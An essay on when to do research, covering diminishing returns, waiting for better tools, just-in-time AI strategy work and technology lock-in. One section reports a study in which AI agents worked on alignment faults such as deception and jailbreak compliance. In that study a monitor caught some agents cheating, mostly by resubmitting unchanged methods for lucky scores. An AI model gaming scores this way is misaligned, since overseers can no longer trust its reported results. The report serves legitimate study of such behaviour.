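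The estimates vary too widely to support a firm conclusion. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. But with the probability ratio fixed at its median, 19 of the 25 ways of combining the relevance estimates with the estimates of total work favour the soon problem. In the second model, with the same probability ratio, only two of the five estimates of past work favour it. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion. He draws only weak advice from the models: people should probably put more effort into the soon scenarios than they were, and neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

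The 3.3 comes mostly from the tenfold difference in total work, which is a guess about how many people will join a field over seventy years. Cotton-Barratt points out that when we average such guesses, we should average 1/*r* and not *r*, because the value of an extra unit of work depends on 1/*r*. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,900 researcher-years of work. The average total is 1,000, but an extra researcher-year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be 190. The chance that few people join makes work on the later problem about five times as valuable as the average total implies, which could more than cancel the soon problem's advantage in the first model.

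Cotton-Barratt also has a less mathematical reason to think that people neglect early scenarios. Somebody who gives an early arrival a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted those years. People don't like to look silly, so they may avoid this work even when the odds justify it. He concedes that people also like problems that are close and concrete, which would draw them toward early scenarios, but he suspects that the fear of looking silly is stronger.

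### Do returns really diminish?

Cotton-Barratt warns in an appendix that the results of both models depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns, so it matters how well that assumption fits actual research.

If returns are logarithmic and the resources going into a field grow exponentially, its output should rise in a straight line. Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in his count of first-rate scientific discoveries in *Scientific Progress* (1978). In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources used to find them have grown exponentially. He admits that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain the drug trend.

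The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Effort rose substantially, while results per researcher fell sharply. The paper's main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

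This fits logarithmic returns quite well. Returns are logarithmic when each equal step of progress takes the same percentage increase in total research. An eighteenfold rise over a little more than forty years is growth of about 7% a year. If the total research ever done grew at the same rate, each two-year doubling needed about 14% more total research than the one before.

But this works only if a doubling is the right unit of progress. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that changing the unit can reverse the result. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose more than 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also criticize Bloom and colleagues for switching units between cases, counting years of life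 saved in medicine but percentage growth in crop yields, although both life expectancy and yields grew roughly in a straight line.

Bloom and colleagues replied that they measure exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit, and that nothing in the critique seriously challenges their finding that such growth is getting harder to achieve. They asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005. Guzey and colleagues also think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed the same, but they object that the 18-fold figure is fragile. It falls to 8-fold in Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which leaves out firms' research on things other than semiconductors.

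The reply is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it doesn't settle the question about timing. People who want to prevent battery fires want a method that works by the deadline, and counting transistors or doublings doesn't measure their chance of getting one. The chip data show that improving a technology at a constant rate takes more and more work, but they support the 1/*x* rule only by analogy when the problem is one that people solve once.

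It also matters why results per researcher fell. Guzey and colleagues suggest that the most talented engineers may have left semiconductors for software and that the big chip companies may have grown slow and bureaucratic. If so, an early researcher-year achieved more than a late one for reasons unrelated to how much work had already been done. They also quote a 2018 interview in which Paul Romer, a Nobel Prize-winning growth economist, gave two possible reasons why more researchers don't bring proportionally faster growth. It may be hard to speed up the flow of ideas in the short run, or the ideas already found may make the remaining ones harder to find, which Romer called "fishing-out". The first would reward spreading the work over more years, while under fishing-out the date itself would not affect the work's value. We can't tell which explanation is right from the total numbers of researchers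 and transistors.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) questioned whether ideas are getting harder to find at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, and the response of patenting to extra research stayed flat or increased, but firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, declined. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can file more of them without having more ideas. The team partly addressed this in the paper's 2025 version, where they found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents.

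These findings count against a general shortage of ideas, but they are compatible with diminishing returns on any one problem. Firms move into new areas as old ones become difficult, so patents across the economy can keep pace even while every area slows down. Bloom himself has said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the open question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it. Researchers working on battery fires can't switch to an easier area, because their aim is to solve that particular problem. It is fairly safe to assume that their returns diminish, but the logarithmic rate is a much less safe assumption.

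Some evidence suggests that returns diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under square-root returns, making a field ten times larger cuts the value of an extra unit of work to about a third, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it to a tenth. The number of first-rate contributors is a questionable measure of progress. Still, the result weakens the case for working on neglected problems, because people who recommend them usually have new fields in mind.

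Cotton-Barratt also found that returns diminished more slowly than logarithmically in a simple calculation. He imagined a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, where researchers work on all of them at once because they can't tell which are easy. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work reduced the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He is sceptical of the set-up because the value of extra work falls slowly only because effort concentrates on fewer and fewer remaining problems, whereas real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

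### How quickly a field stops being neglected

The table below compares a neglected problem with a crowded one that will receive 1,000 researcher-years of work before its deadline. It shows how many times more valuable an extra researcher-year is on the neglected problem, and how relevant that work must be, relative to work on the crowded problem, to be equally valuable.

| Total work on the neglected problem by its deadline (researcher-years) | Advantage, logarithmic returns | Break-even relevance | Advantage, square-root returns | Break-even relevance |
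|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 5% | 4.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 300 | 3.3 | 30% | 1.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Most of the advantage of working in a field with few researchers disappears while the field is still small. Under logarithmic returns, growth from 10 to 100 researcher-years removes nine-tenths of it. Calling a problem neglected can be enough to attract more researchers. If fifty people read the same argument and each spends four years on a problem that would otherwise have received 100 researcher-years, the total becomes 300 and the advantage drops from 10 to 3.3. Each of them may have decided correctly on the information they had, but they would have done better to find out what the others were planning.

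The comparison also depends on how much relevance early work loses. Ord's suggestion that early research might have less than a tenth of the value of late research already allows for duplicated effort, so using it here would count crowding twice. In the earlier illustration, the two losses from nearsightedness alone left 31% of the value. At that relevance, work on the neglected problem is better only if the problem will receive less than about 310 researcher-years under logarithmic returns, or about 100 under square-root returns. If aim worsens as slowly as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed, with a median ratio of 1.5, relevance is about 67% and the limits rise to about 670 researcher-years under logarithmic returns and 440 under square-root returns.

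The choice of returns curve also changes the results that favoured early deadlines. If we replace the tenfold difference in Cotton-Barratt's first model with its square root, the soon problem's advantage falls from 3.3 to 1.04, so the soon and later problems are about equally worth working on. For the field that grows by 25% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of a deadline in year 5, the advantage of starting at once falls from 5.6 to 1.7. Under square-root returns, early work has to be at least 58% as relevant as work in year 10 to justify starting at once, compared with 18% under logarithmic returns.

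## When should research wait for better tools?

In the battery example, the work got easier each year because the instruments improved. When tools improve at a steady and predictable rate, we can calculate how long a researcher should wait. But the calculation's assumptions fit a spacecraft or a supercomputer better than they fit most research.

### The waiting rule

The rule comes from *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The paper is partly a joke (one suggested use of the wait before buying a computer is a trip to the beach), but the mathematics is sound. In the paper's example, an astronomer has a fixed budget for one computer, which will run one long calculation. The computing power this budget buys doubles every 18 months, so a calculation that starts later will run faster.

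Say that the job would take *T* years at today's speed, and that speed doubles every *d* years. If the astronomer waits *s* years before buying the computer, the number of years until the job is finished is

*s* + *T* × 2^(−*s*/*d*)

Waiting longer increases the first term and shrinks the second. At the start, each extra day of waiting shortens the calculation by *T* ln 2/*d* days. Waiting therefore pays only if that number is greater than 1, which means

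*T* > *d*/ln 2

Above this threshold, the astronomer should keep waiting until one more day of waiting saves exactly one day of computing. That point comes after

*s* = *d* × log₂(*T* ln 2/*d*)

years. The job then takes *d*/ln 2 years, however long it would have taken at the start. With a doubling time of 18 months, the threshold is about 2.2 years, or 26 months.

| Length of job at today's speed (years) | Best wait (years) | Finished after (years) |
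|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 10.5 |

The starting date does not need to be exact. For the ten-year job, waiting either two or five years instead of 3.3 delays the finish by only about six months.

### Kennedy's wait calculation

The same reasoning applies to interstellar travel, where the crew can't change engines on the way. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap" in which civilisations keep postponing the voyage because whoever leaves can expect a faster ship to overtake them. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls the same idea the "incessant obsolescence postulate". Kennedy found that the trap doesn't last forever, because ships that leave before a certain date get overtaken but waiting past that date delays arrival.

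Kennedy's answer for Barnard's Star, six light years away, was to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). He thought it would be wrong to wait longer in the hope of a breakthrough, because a discovery in one field is unlikely to change the overall growth rate much (quoted in Centauri Dreams).

Whether a crew should wait for faster engines depends on how quickly speeds grow. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared the first steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 probe and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. He gives Kennedy's nominal doubling time as 100 years. If speed doubles every 100 years, waiting helps only on journeys that would take more than 144 years with today's engines, so a crew facing a 100-year journey should leave at once.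 If speed doubles every 15 years, that threshold falls to about 22 years, and the same crew should wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now.

Heller doesn't claim that the historical growth will continue. *Simulations* (2012) similarly warns that Moore's Law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Waiting can still save time if growth stops early, provided the job is long enough. If computers stop improving after one year, the astronomer who waits 3.3 years to start the ten-year job will finish after 9.6 years, slightly sooner than if she had started immediately. If they stop improving on the first day, she'll finish after 13.3 years.

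### Where the rule breaks down

The astronomer and the space travellers must keep the tools they start with, but most researchers can switch. If the ten-year calculation could move to a faster machine whenever one came out, starting immediately would finish it in 3.7 years, compared with 5.5 years under the waiting rule. Early work would no longer delay the result, but it would contribute little, so waiting would save labour without bringing the result forward. Over five years of continuous upgrades, about 6% of the work is done in the first year and 41% in the last.

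Better tools also speed up only some steps. Suppose a ten-year study of battery fires needs eight years to age the cells and two to run simulations. Better computers shorten only the simulations, and two years is below the 26-month threshold, so the study should start now. The computer architect Gene Amdahl similarly argued in 1967, as quoted in *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017), that the sequential overhead in a computation would by itself limit a machine's throughput. If tools can't speed up a quarter of a project, they can't make the whole project more than four times faster. This limit often applies to research with many steps that must be done in order.

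The waiting rule also ignores what people learn by doing the work. Even when the rule favours waiting, it applies only to the main job, so the astronomer could spend the 3.3 years on small trial runs. If these teach her to do the full calculation 20% faster, she'll finish after 5.1 years instead of 5.5. Early users may also get results while others wait. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer that made a new method of analysis feasible. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after the machine was finished, and sixteen of the newer processors could have matched it. The builders would have got more computing power per dollar by waiting, but by then they already had a working method.

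Finally, the rule gives the earliest finishing date, which may still be too late. Suppose the astronomer needs results in five years. She can't finish the ten-year job by then, but she can choose a smaller one. If she starts immediately, she can complete five years' worth of work at today's speed, but if she waits 2.8 years, she can complete eight years' worth. In general, somebody who can't change tools midway gets the most done by starting *d*/ln 2 years before the deadline, or immediately if the deadline is closer than that. Starting that late is risky if the deadline might come early.

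### Postponing the engineering

AI coding tools have made whether to wait a practical question for researchers who write software. Early in 2025, Daniel Paleka, who works on AI safety, resolved not to start any large project without a clear reason for doing it now. He argued that writing research code had become much faster since 2021, while progress on skills such as coming up with ideas had been slower. He suggested assuming that coding time halves every year, so a researcher planning a big technical project should first explain why it has to happen this year and not in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

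On that assumption, the waiting rule gives a threshold of about 17 months, and a project with less coding than that will still be finished soonest if the researcher starts today. Paleka's argument therefore has to be about saving labour, and the saving depends on how much of the project is coding. A project with eight months of coding and four of thinking takes a year if it starts now, but six months if it starts two years from now. For a project with two months of coding and ten of thinking, the same delay saves only six weeks.

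A researcher with several projects can get the benefit of waiting without being idle. Suppose she has two projects, one all coding and the other all thinking, that would each take a year if started now. She does each project with the tools available when it starts, and a year from now better tools will halve the coding time. If she codes first, she'll finish both projects in 24 months. If she does the thinking first, the coding will take only six months, and she'll finish both in 18.

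Paleka tested his advice on five papers he had contributed to in 2024. He thought a paper showing how to extract part of a commercial language model was well timed, because researchers should normally publish security flaws promptly. He thought the same of a paper on how models refuse requests, because other researchers soon built on it. He regretted the timing of a competition on attacking and defending language models, which took a lot of engineering and used models that were soon out of date. He also thought a 56-page paper on AI forecasting could have been a quick 15-page one. He concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, although his comments clearly fault only two of the five.

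This was one person judging his own work, partly by the expected performance of tools that didn't exist yet. He also makes broad exceptions for research that other people need before they can continue, projects that build lasting skills, evidence for current policy debates, and new research agendas, whose ideas take time to spread. Much of the early research defended in previous sections would qualify. The advice is most useful for large engineering projects that nobody needs yet.

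### Just-in-time research

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, make a broader argument about AI strategy, the study of which decisions people will face as AI advances and how to make them well. The field has more open questions than researchers can handle. At some point, AI systems will greatly increase the capacity to work on them, and more people will be paying attention as well. Extra research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless somebody uses it before that point or it helps bring about the new capacity. The three conclude that researchers should concentrate on questions that people need answered before then, a policy they call "just-in-time".

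To make this concrete, they consider a period that ends a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. The hundredfold increase defines the period, so the argument still works if the increase comes later, though fewer questions can then wait.

Under the 1/*x* rule from the previous section, if a question will receive 100 times as much work before anybody needs the answer, a unit of work on it now is worth about 1% of what it would otherwise be worth. If somebody needs the answer next year, work done after that doesn't reduce the value of work done now. Work on two equally important and neglected questions can therefore differ in value by a factor of 100 because of when people need the answers.

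Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think that research on the later stages of AI development should wait by default, unless there is a specific reason to do it now. They would postpone most work on how to divide up distant galaxies, or on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents. They would study now which of society's checks and balances will stop functioning as AI takes on a larger role, and which early decisions will be hard to reverse.

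They allow several exceptions. Even when a question can wait, they recommend a low-effort first attempt, in case it can't wait as long as they think. They also give priority to developing better concepts, since AI systems may learn to do research within an existing framework before they can devise a good new one. Some questions may take a long time because the steps must be done one after another. One of their examples is how entities of vastly different sizes and abilities could have healthy relationships with each other. The answer might not matter for a long time, but reaching it could require new theory.

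A commenter pointed out that strategy is among the most purely intellectual kinds of work. Other preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them, involve delays that faster thinking can't remove. The just-in-time argument is therefore much weaker for building a vaccine factory than for writing an essay on space law, even if the dangers they address are equally far off.

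### What if the help never comes?

Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that postponability matters but thought it should count as a discount instead of ruling questions out. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a question will receive more than 100 times as much work later, and a 50% chance that it will receive no appreciable extra work. Work on it now keeps about half of its value, since

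0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

If the chance of massive help is 90%, the work keeps about 11% of its value. The commenter thought a probability much higher than 90% would be hard to justify, because AI might become good at engineering well before philosophy, outsiders might not have access to the best systems, or people might need the answer sooner than expected, since ideas have to circulate before anyone acts on them.

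Even with a discount of one half, a researcher should choose a later-stage question if the best available project on it is more than twice as good as the best one on an early question, which may well be the case. The commenter also calculated that, with logarithmic returns, a whole field should do half as much total work on a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken as on an equally important question with no such chance, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90%. Even a tenth would be far more work than a quick first attempt.

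Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but objected to treating postponability as a simple discount. Present work on a postponable question matters mainly if the help doesn't arrive, so researchers should ask how much they could achieve specifically in that case. He expected futures without the help to go worse overall, but was unsure whether research would make more difference in them. Researchers might also be able to make the help more likely to arrive.

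This correction can raise or lower the estimated value of present research. With a 50% chance of AI help, research that would be three times as useful without that help as the simple calculation assumes is worth 1.5 times its original value, so there is no discount. If it would be only a fifth as useful, it keeps about a tenth of its original value. Nobody in the exchange estimated this factor, though it could matter as much as the probability of AI help.

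They also continued to disagree about the probability. Cotton-Barratt thought confidence above 90% could be reasonable for problems that lie well beyond the point where AI help becomes easy to get. He compared this to people before the Industrial Revolution predicting that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The comparison works for questions as remote as how to divide up galaxies, but it is less convincing for questions that AI itself will make urgent, because the progress that makes AI help available may also bring the deadline forward.

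### Does AI add to human work or multiply it?

So far, we have counted AI research towards the same total as human research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative model, in which human experts increasingly manage AI researchers. Progress then depends on how well people can direct the AI's work and judge the results, so the better they understand the subject, the more useful research they can get from it.

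Suppose people have put 10 researcher-years into a problem. In the additive case, AI systems later contribute the equivalent of 1,000 more. One extra human year raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011, or about 0.1%. In the multiplicative case, AI makes human understanding 100 times as productive, so one extra year raises the output from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10%. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the extra year depends only on the percentage increase, so it is worth about a hundred times as much in the multiplicative case as in the additive one. That is the same value it would have without AI help, since going from 10 to 11 is also a 10% increase.

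The just-in-time argument therefore depends heavily on the additive model. If human understanding multiplies what AI can do, even a hundredfold increase in capacity is no reason to put off learning about a problem. One commenter on the Forethought proposal compared this to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the work well yourself.

The multiplicative model may describe only a short period. One person who replied to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* predicted that a shortage of human supervisors with the right expertise wouldn't hold research back for long, and preferred to work on scalable oversight (methods for checking AI work that people can't easily judge themselves) because the gains would apply to every problem. Another reader found language models useful only on subjects where he already almost knew the answer, since he could then recognise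 the convincing wrong answers they usually gave first. He wasn't sure whether this would change as the models improved.

One kind of groundwork would also be valuable on both models. A third participant suggested looking for problems that AI can't yet help with much, but that people could make suitable for AI with a few years of work. A researcher might, for example, replace a vague worry about battery safety with a test that gives every design a score. An AI system could then try thousands of designs without needing an expert to judge each one.

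### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for very different kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave it problems with clear scores. Anthropic employs Kirchner and hosted Chen as a research fellow, so this is partly a company's study of its own product.

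They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For each fault, AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a way to retrain a small model, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the small model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

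The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For each fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these were resubmissions of an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and none became a reported method.

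For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to spend on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about \$130, not counting the graphics processors. The researchers earned \$150 an hour, or up to \$1,200 per idea.

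The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and couldn't see a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have done well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed an average of 8.6 hours. The results show that agents can search cheaply and quickly once a score exists, but not that they have better ideas than a researcher who is free to test and revise her own.

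Another part of the study is relevant to the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that human direction added little on these tasks. But both groups had access to the same earlier literature, and people had built the benchmarks. When the team removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. With only one run in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result fits the idea that agents depend on earlier human research even when they don't need human direction.

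Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no such score. They took the central research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' findings weren't public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, \$3,000 in model fees, extra credit for graphics processors and full internet access. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

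The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those in the original papers, but then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half of their budget for model fees. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

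Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system to check whether the choice of model or supporting software had caused the failures, and saw nearly all of them again. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

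These results support Paleka's distinction between implementation and ideas. The model surpassed the best human proposals within a working day when it could compare methods on benchmarks, but made little progress when the task included defining a good answer. As of mid-2026, researchers therefore had good reason to postpone work on improving a known score, but much less reason to postpone choosing the question or working out how to measure success.

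Even for problems with a clear score, slow experiments can slow the agents down. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try so many ideas because each training run took only half an hour, and that harder faults might show up only when a model works for days at a time. If each trial took a week, five agents working in parallel would need about seven months to test 150 methods, no matter how quickly they thought of them. And if a fault has no benchmark yet, the agents can't start until somebody has noticed it and found a way to measure it.

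## When does waiting for clarity mean coming too late?

Waiting can help researchers aim their work better and give them better tools, but it is worthwhile only if people can still change the technology once the research is done. The car would have been easy to redesign in 1908, but nobody could have predicted what leaded petrol and exhaust fumes would do to city air. Today the damage is obvious, but changing the car also means changing refineries, filling stations and roads.

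### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify restricting it. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Change gets harder because other technologies come to depend on the first one, so altering it means altering them too.

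This means that research becomes more relevant as the technology's form becomes clear, but people also become less able to act on the findings. Taken literally, the dilemma leaves no good time for research on a technology's harms.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that several decades of experience refute the extreme version of this worry. A new machine often does harm in a familiar way, by burning fuel or releasing a known pollutant, and people can study the harm without understanding everything about the machine. Most major successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over the previous forty years involved harms of this kind. The hardest cases were those in which scientists discovered that something already in wide use did damage in a way they hadn't known about, such as the smog that car exhaust forms in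 sunlight, or the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons.

Parson's distinction helps decide when to do research. Research on how a kind of harm happens can start early because it doesn't depend on which design people adopt. In the battery example, researchers could study how heat spreads from one cell to the next long before they know the chemistry. But most of the successes Parson describes involved a delay, with millions of dirty cars on the road before anybody cleaned them up. He counts a late cleanup as a success only where nature can recover in the meantime.

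### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply, does little damage and costs little to undo. In practice, Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this means that decision-makers should keep several technical options open and prefer those with low fixed costs when they don't know what a correction would cost. They should also be wary of technologies with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure.

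Suppose a town wants to buy \$100 million worth of storage batteries. It could order one large installation, or ten small ones at \$11 million each, delivered one a year. In year 3 somebody discovers a fire hazard, and refitting a battery costs half its price. Refitting the large installation would cost \$50 million, while refitting the three small ones already delivered would cost \$16.5 million, and the other seven can be built without the fault. Buying in stages costs \$10 million extra and saves \$33.5 million if there is a fault, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of a fault is above about 30%.

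The town has to estimate that chance before it has any experience of the batteries. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, thinks this undermines Collingridge's advice to pay for flexibility, because people who can't foresee a problem can't tell how much flexibility to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the pollution either. Future mistakes may also turn out to be trivial, and flexibility can be the wrong priority when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

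Croy is right that reversibility needs some ability to predict, but a rough prediction may be enough. The town only needs to know whether the chance of a fault is closer to 5% or 60%. Croy thinks total ignorance is unusual, since people could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908. He would settle for including some easily corrected options among the designs under development. This is useful work that researchers can do early, because continuing to develop a second design doesn't require knowing what will go wrong with the first.

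Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge favoured small steps, while a problem such as climate change seems to require fast change on a huge scale. They suggest that small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

Waiting is safer when a decision can be reversed at low cost. If manufacturers can cheaply replace a part after the batteries go on sale, a result that arrives two years late still prevents most of the fires.

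### How waiting goes wrong

Waiting is more dangerous when mistakes are harder to correct. The most obvious danger is that the technology arrives earlier than expected. If the home batteries go on sale in year 8, a researcher who planned to start in year 10 will be two years too late.

People can underestimate the lead time even when they know the arrival date. If testing and refitting the batteries take seven years instead of four, research begun in year 15 is three years late. This is easy to do because the researcher controls the first year but depends on regulators and factory managers for the rest.

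The design may also lock in before its problems are visible. If manufacturers commit to a chemistry in year 12, and cells catch fire only after ten years of use, anyone who waits to see the problem will be too late to influence that choice, however quickly they work afterwards.

People may also not notice the last good moment to begin, especially if they can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. Forecasts can make this worse. Someone who needs five years to prepare, and who estimates each year that a technology is ten years away, will keep deciding that there is time to spare.

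### A rule for an uncertain arrival date

The following rule is only an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose the relevance of research grows at a rate *g* per year, and the technology has a constant chance *h* per year of arriving. Research is worth nothing after arrival. A researcher who waits *t* years will do work that is *e*^(*gt*) times as relevant, but the chance that the technology hasn't arrived by then is only *e*^(−*ht*). Waiting therefore multiplies the expected value of the work by

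*e*^((*g* − *h*)*t*)

This is more than 1 when *g* is greater than *h*, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the growth rate of relevance is higher than the yearly chance of arrival.

If relevance rises tenfold in 25 years, *g* is ln 10/25, or about 0.09 per year. The tenfold rise loosely follows Ord's guess about specific research, though he didn't say how long the rise would take.

| Yearly chance of arrival (*h*) | Chance of no arrival within 25 years | Value after waiting 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
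|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 47% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.06 | 22% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.12 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Suppose waiting 25 years makes research ten times as relevant, but the research is useful only if the technology hasn't arrived by then. If the technology has a 3% chance of arriving each year, waiting makes the work's expected value about 4.7 times as high. If the yearly chance is 12%, waiting halves the expected value, because there is only a 5% chance that the technology still hasn't arrived after 25 years.

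The result is very sensitive to *g*. If relevance takes 50 years to rise tenfold, *g* is about 0.046, and a 6% yearly chance of arrival is too high to justify waiting. The median guess of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was a ratio of 1.5 between the nearer problem and the more distant one. If that reflects a difference of about 35 years, *g* is only 0.012, and waiting is not worthwhile when the yearly chance of arrival is above 1.2%. This is a loose use of their answers, because they were comparing two problems at one date, but it shows that the case for waiting depends on relevance rising quickly.

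The rule's least realistic assumption is that the rates are constant. Under that assumption, if *g* is greater than *h* today, it stays greater forever, and the researcher never starts. In reality, relevance stops growing once the technology's form is clear, and the chance of arrival usually rises as the technology matures. If *h* starts at 0.03 and rises by 0.004 a year, it overtakes a *g* of 0.09 after about fifteen and a half years, which is then the best time to start.

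The two rates also tend to jump together. A working prototype may settle which design will win and also show that arrival is close. Suppose the prototype raises the yearly chance of arrival to 30%. If someone waited for it and needs five years to finish the research and get the result into use, they have only a 22% chance of being in time. Waiting for clarity is safest when it comes from something other than progress on the technology itself, such as basic research on how a harm occurs.

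If *h* is constant, lead time doesn't affect the choice between starting now and waiting. For example, if *h* is 0.12 and results take five years to reach users, the chance that the technology arrives in those five years cuts the value of the research by 45%, whenever the work starts. Lead time does affect the choice when people know roughly when the technology will arrive, because it then sets a deadline for starting.

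The rule can also undervalue late work. If research done after arrival keeps a fifth of its value, waiting 25 years with *h* at 0.12 multiplies the expected value by 2.4 instead of 0.5. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile when a technology is easy to correct after it arrives, even if it may arrive soon. The rule also leaves out improving tools, crowding, and what later researchers learn from early work. And it assumes that all the work happens at one time, although a field with twenty researchers can put five on the problem now and the rest later.

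### How light-water reactors locked in

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Nuclear Engineering International points out that this outcome would not have been clear in the first years of civilian nuclear power, when gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Reactors using heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, were another option. Pressurised water reactors, a type of light-water reactor, also dominate among plants now under construction.

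Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used this history to illustrate a theory that when technologies improve with use, one with an early lead can take over the market even if it is inferior. Cowan argued that light water reactors won largely because the US Navy had adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines. This gave them a head start when a civilian market appeared, and they were entrenched by the time rival designs were ready.

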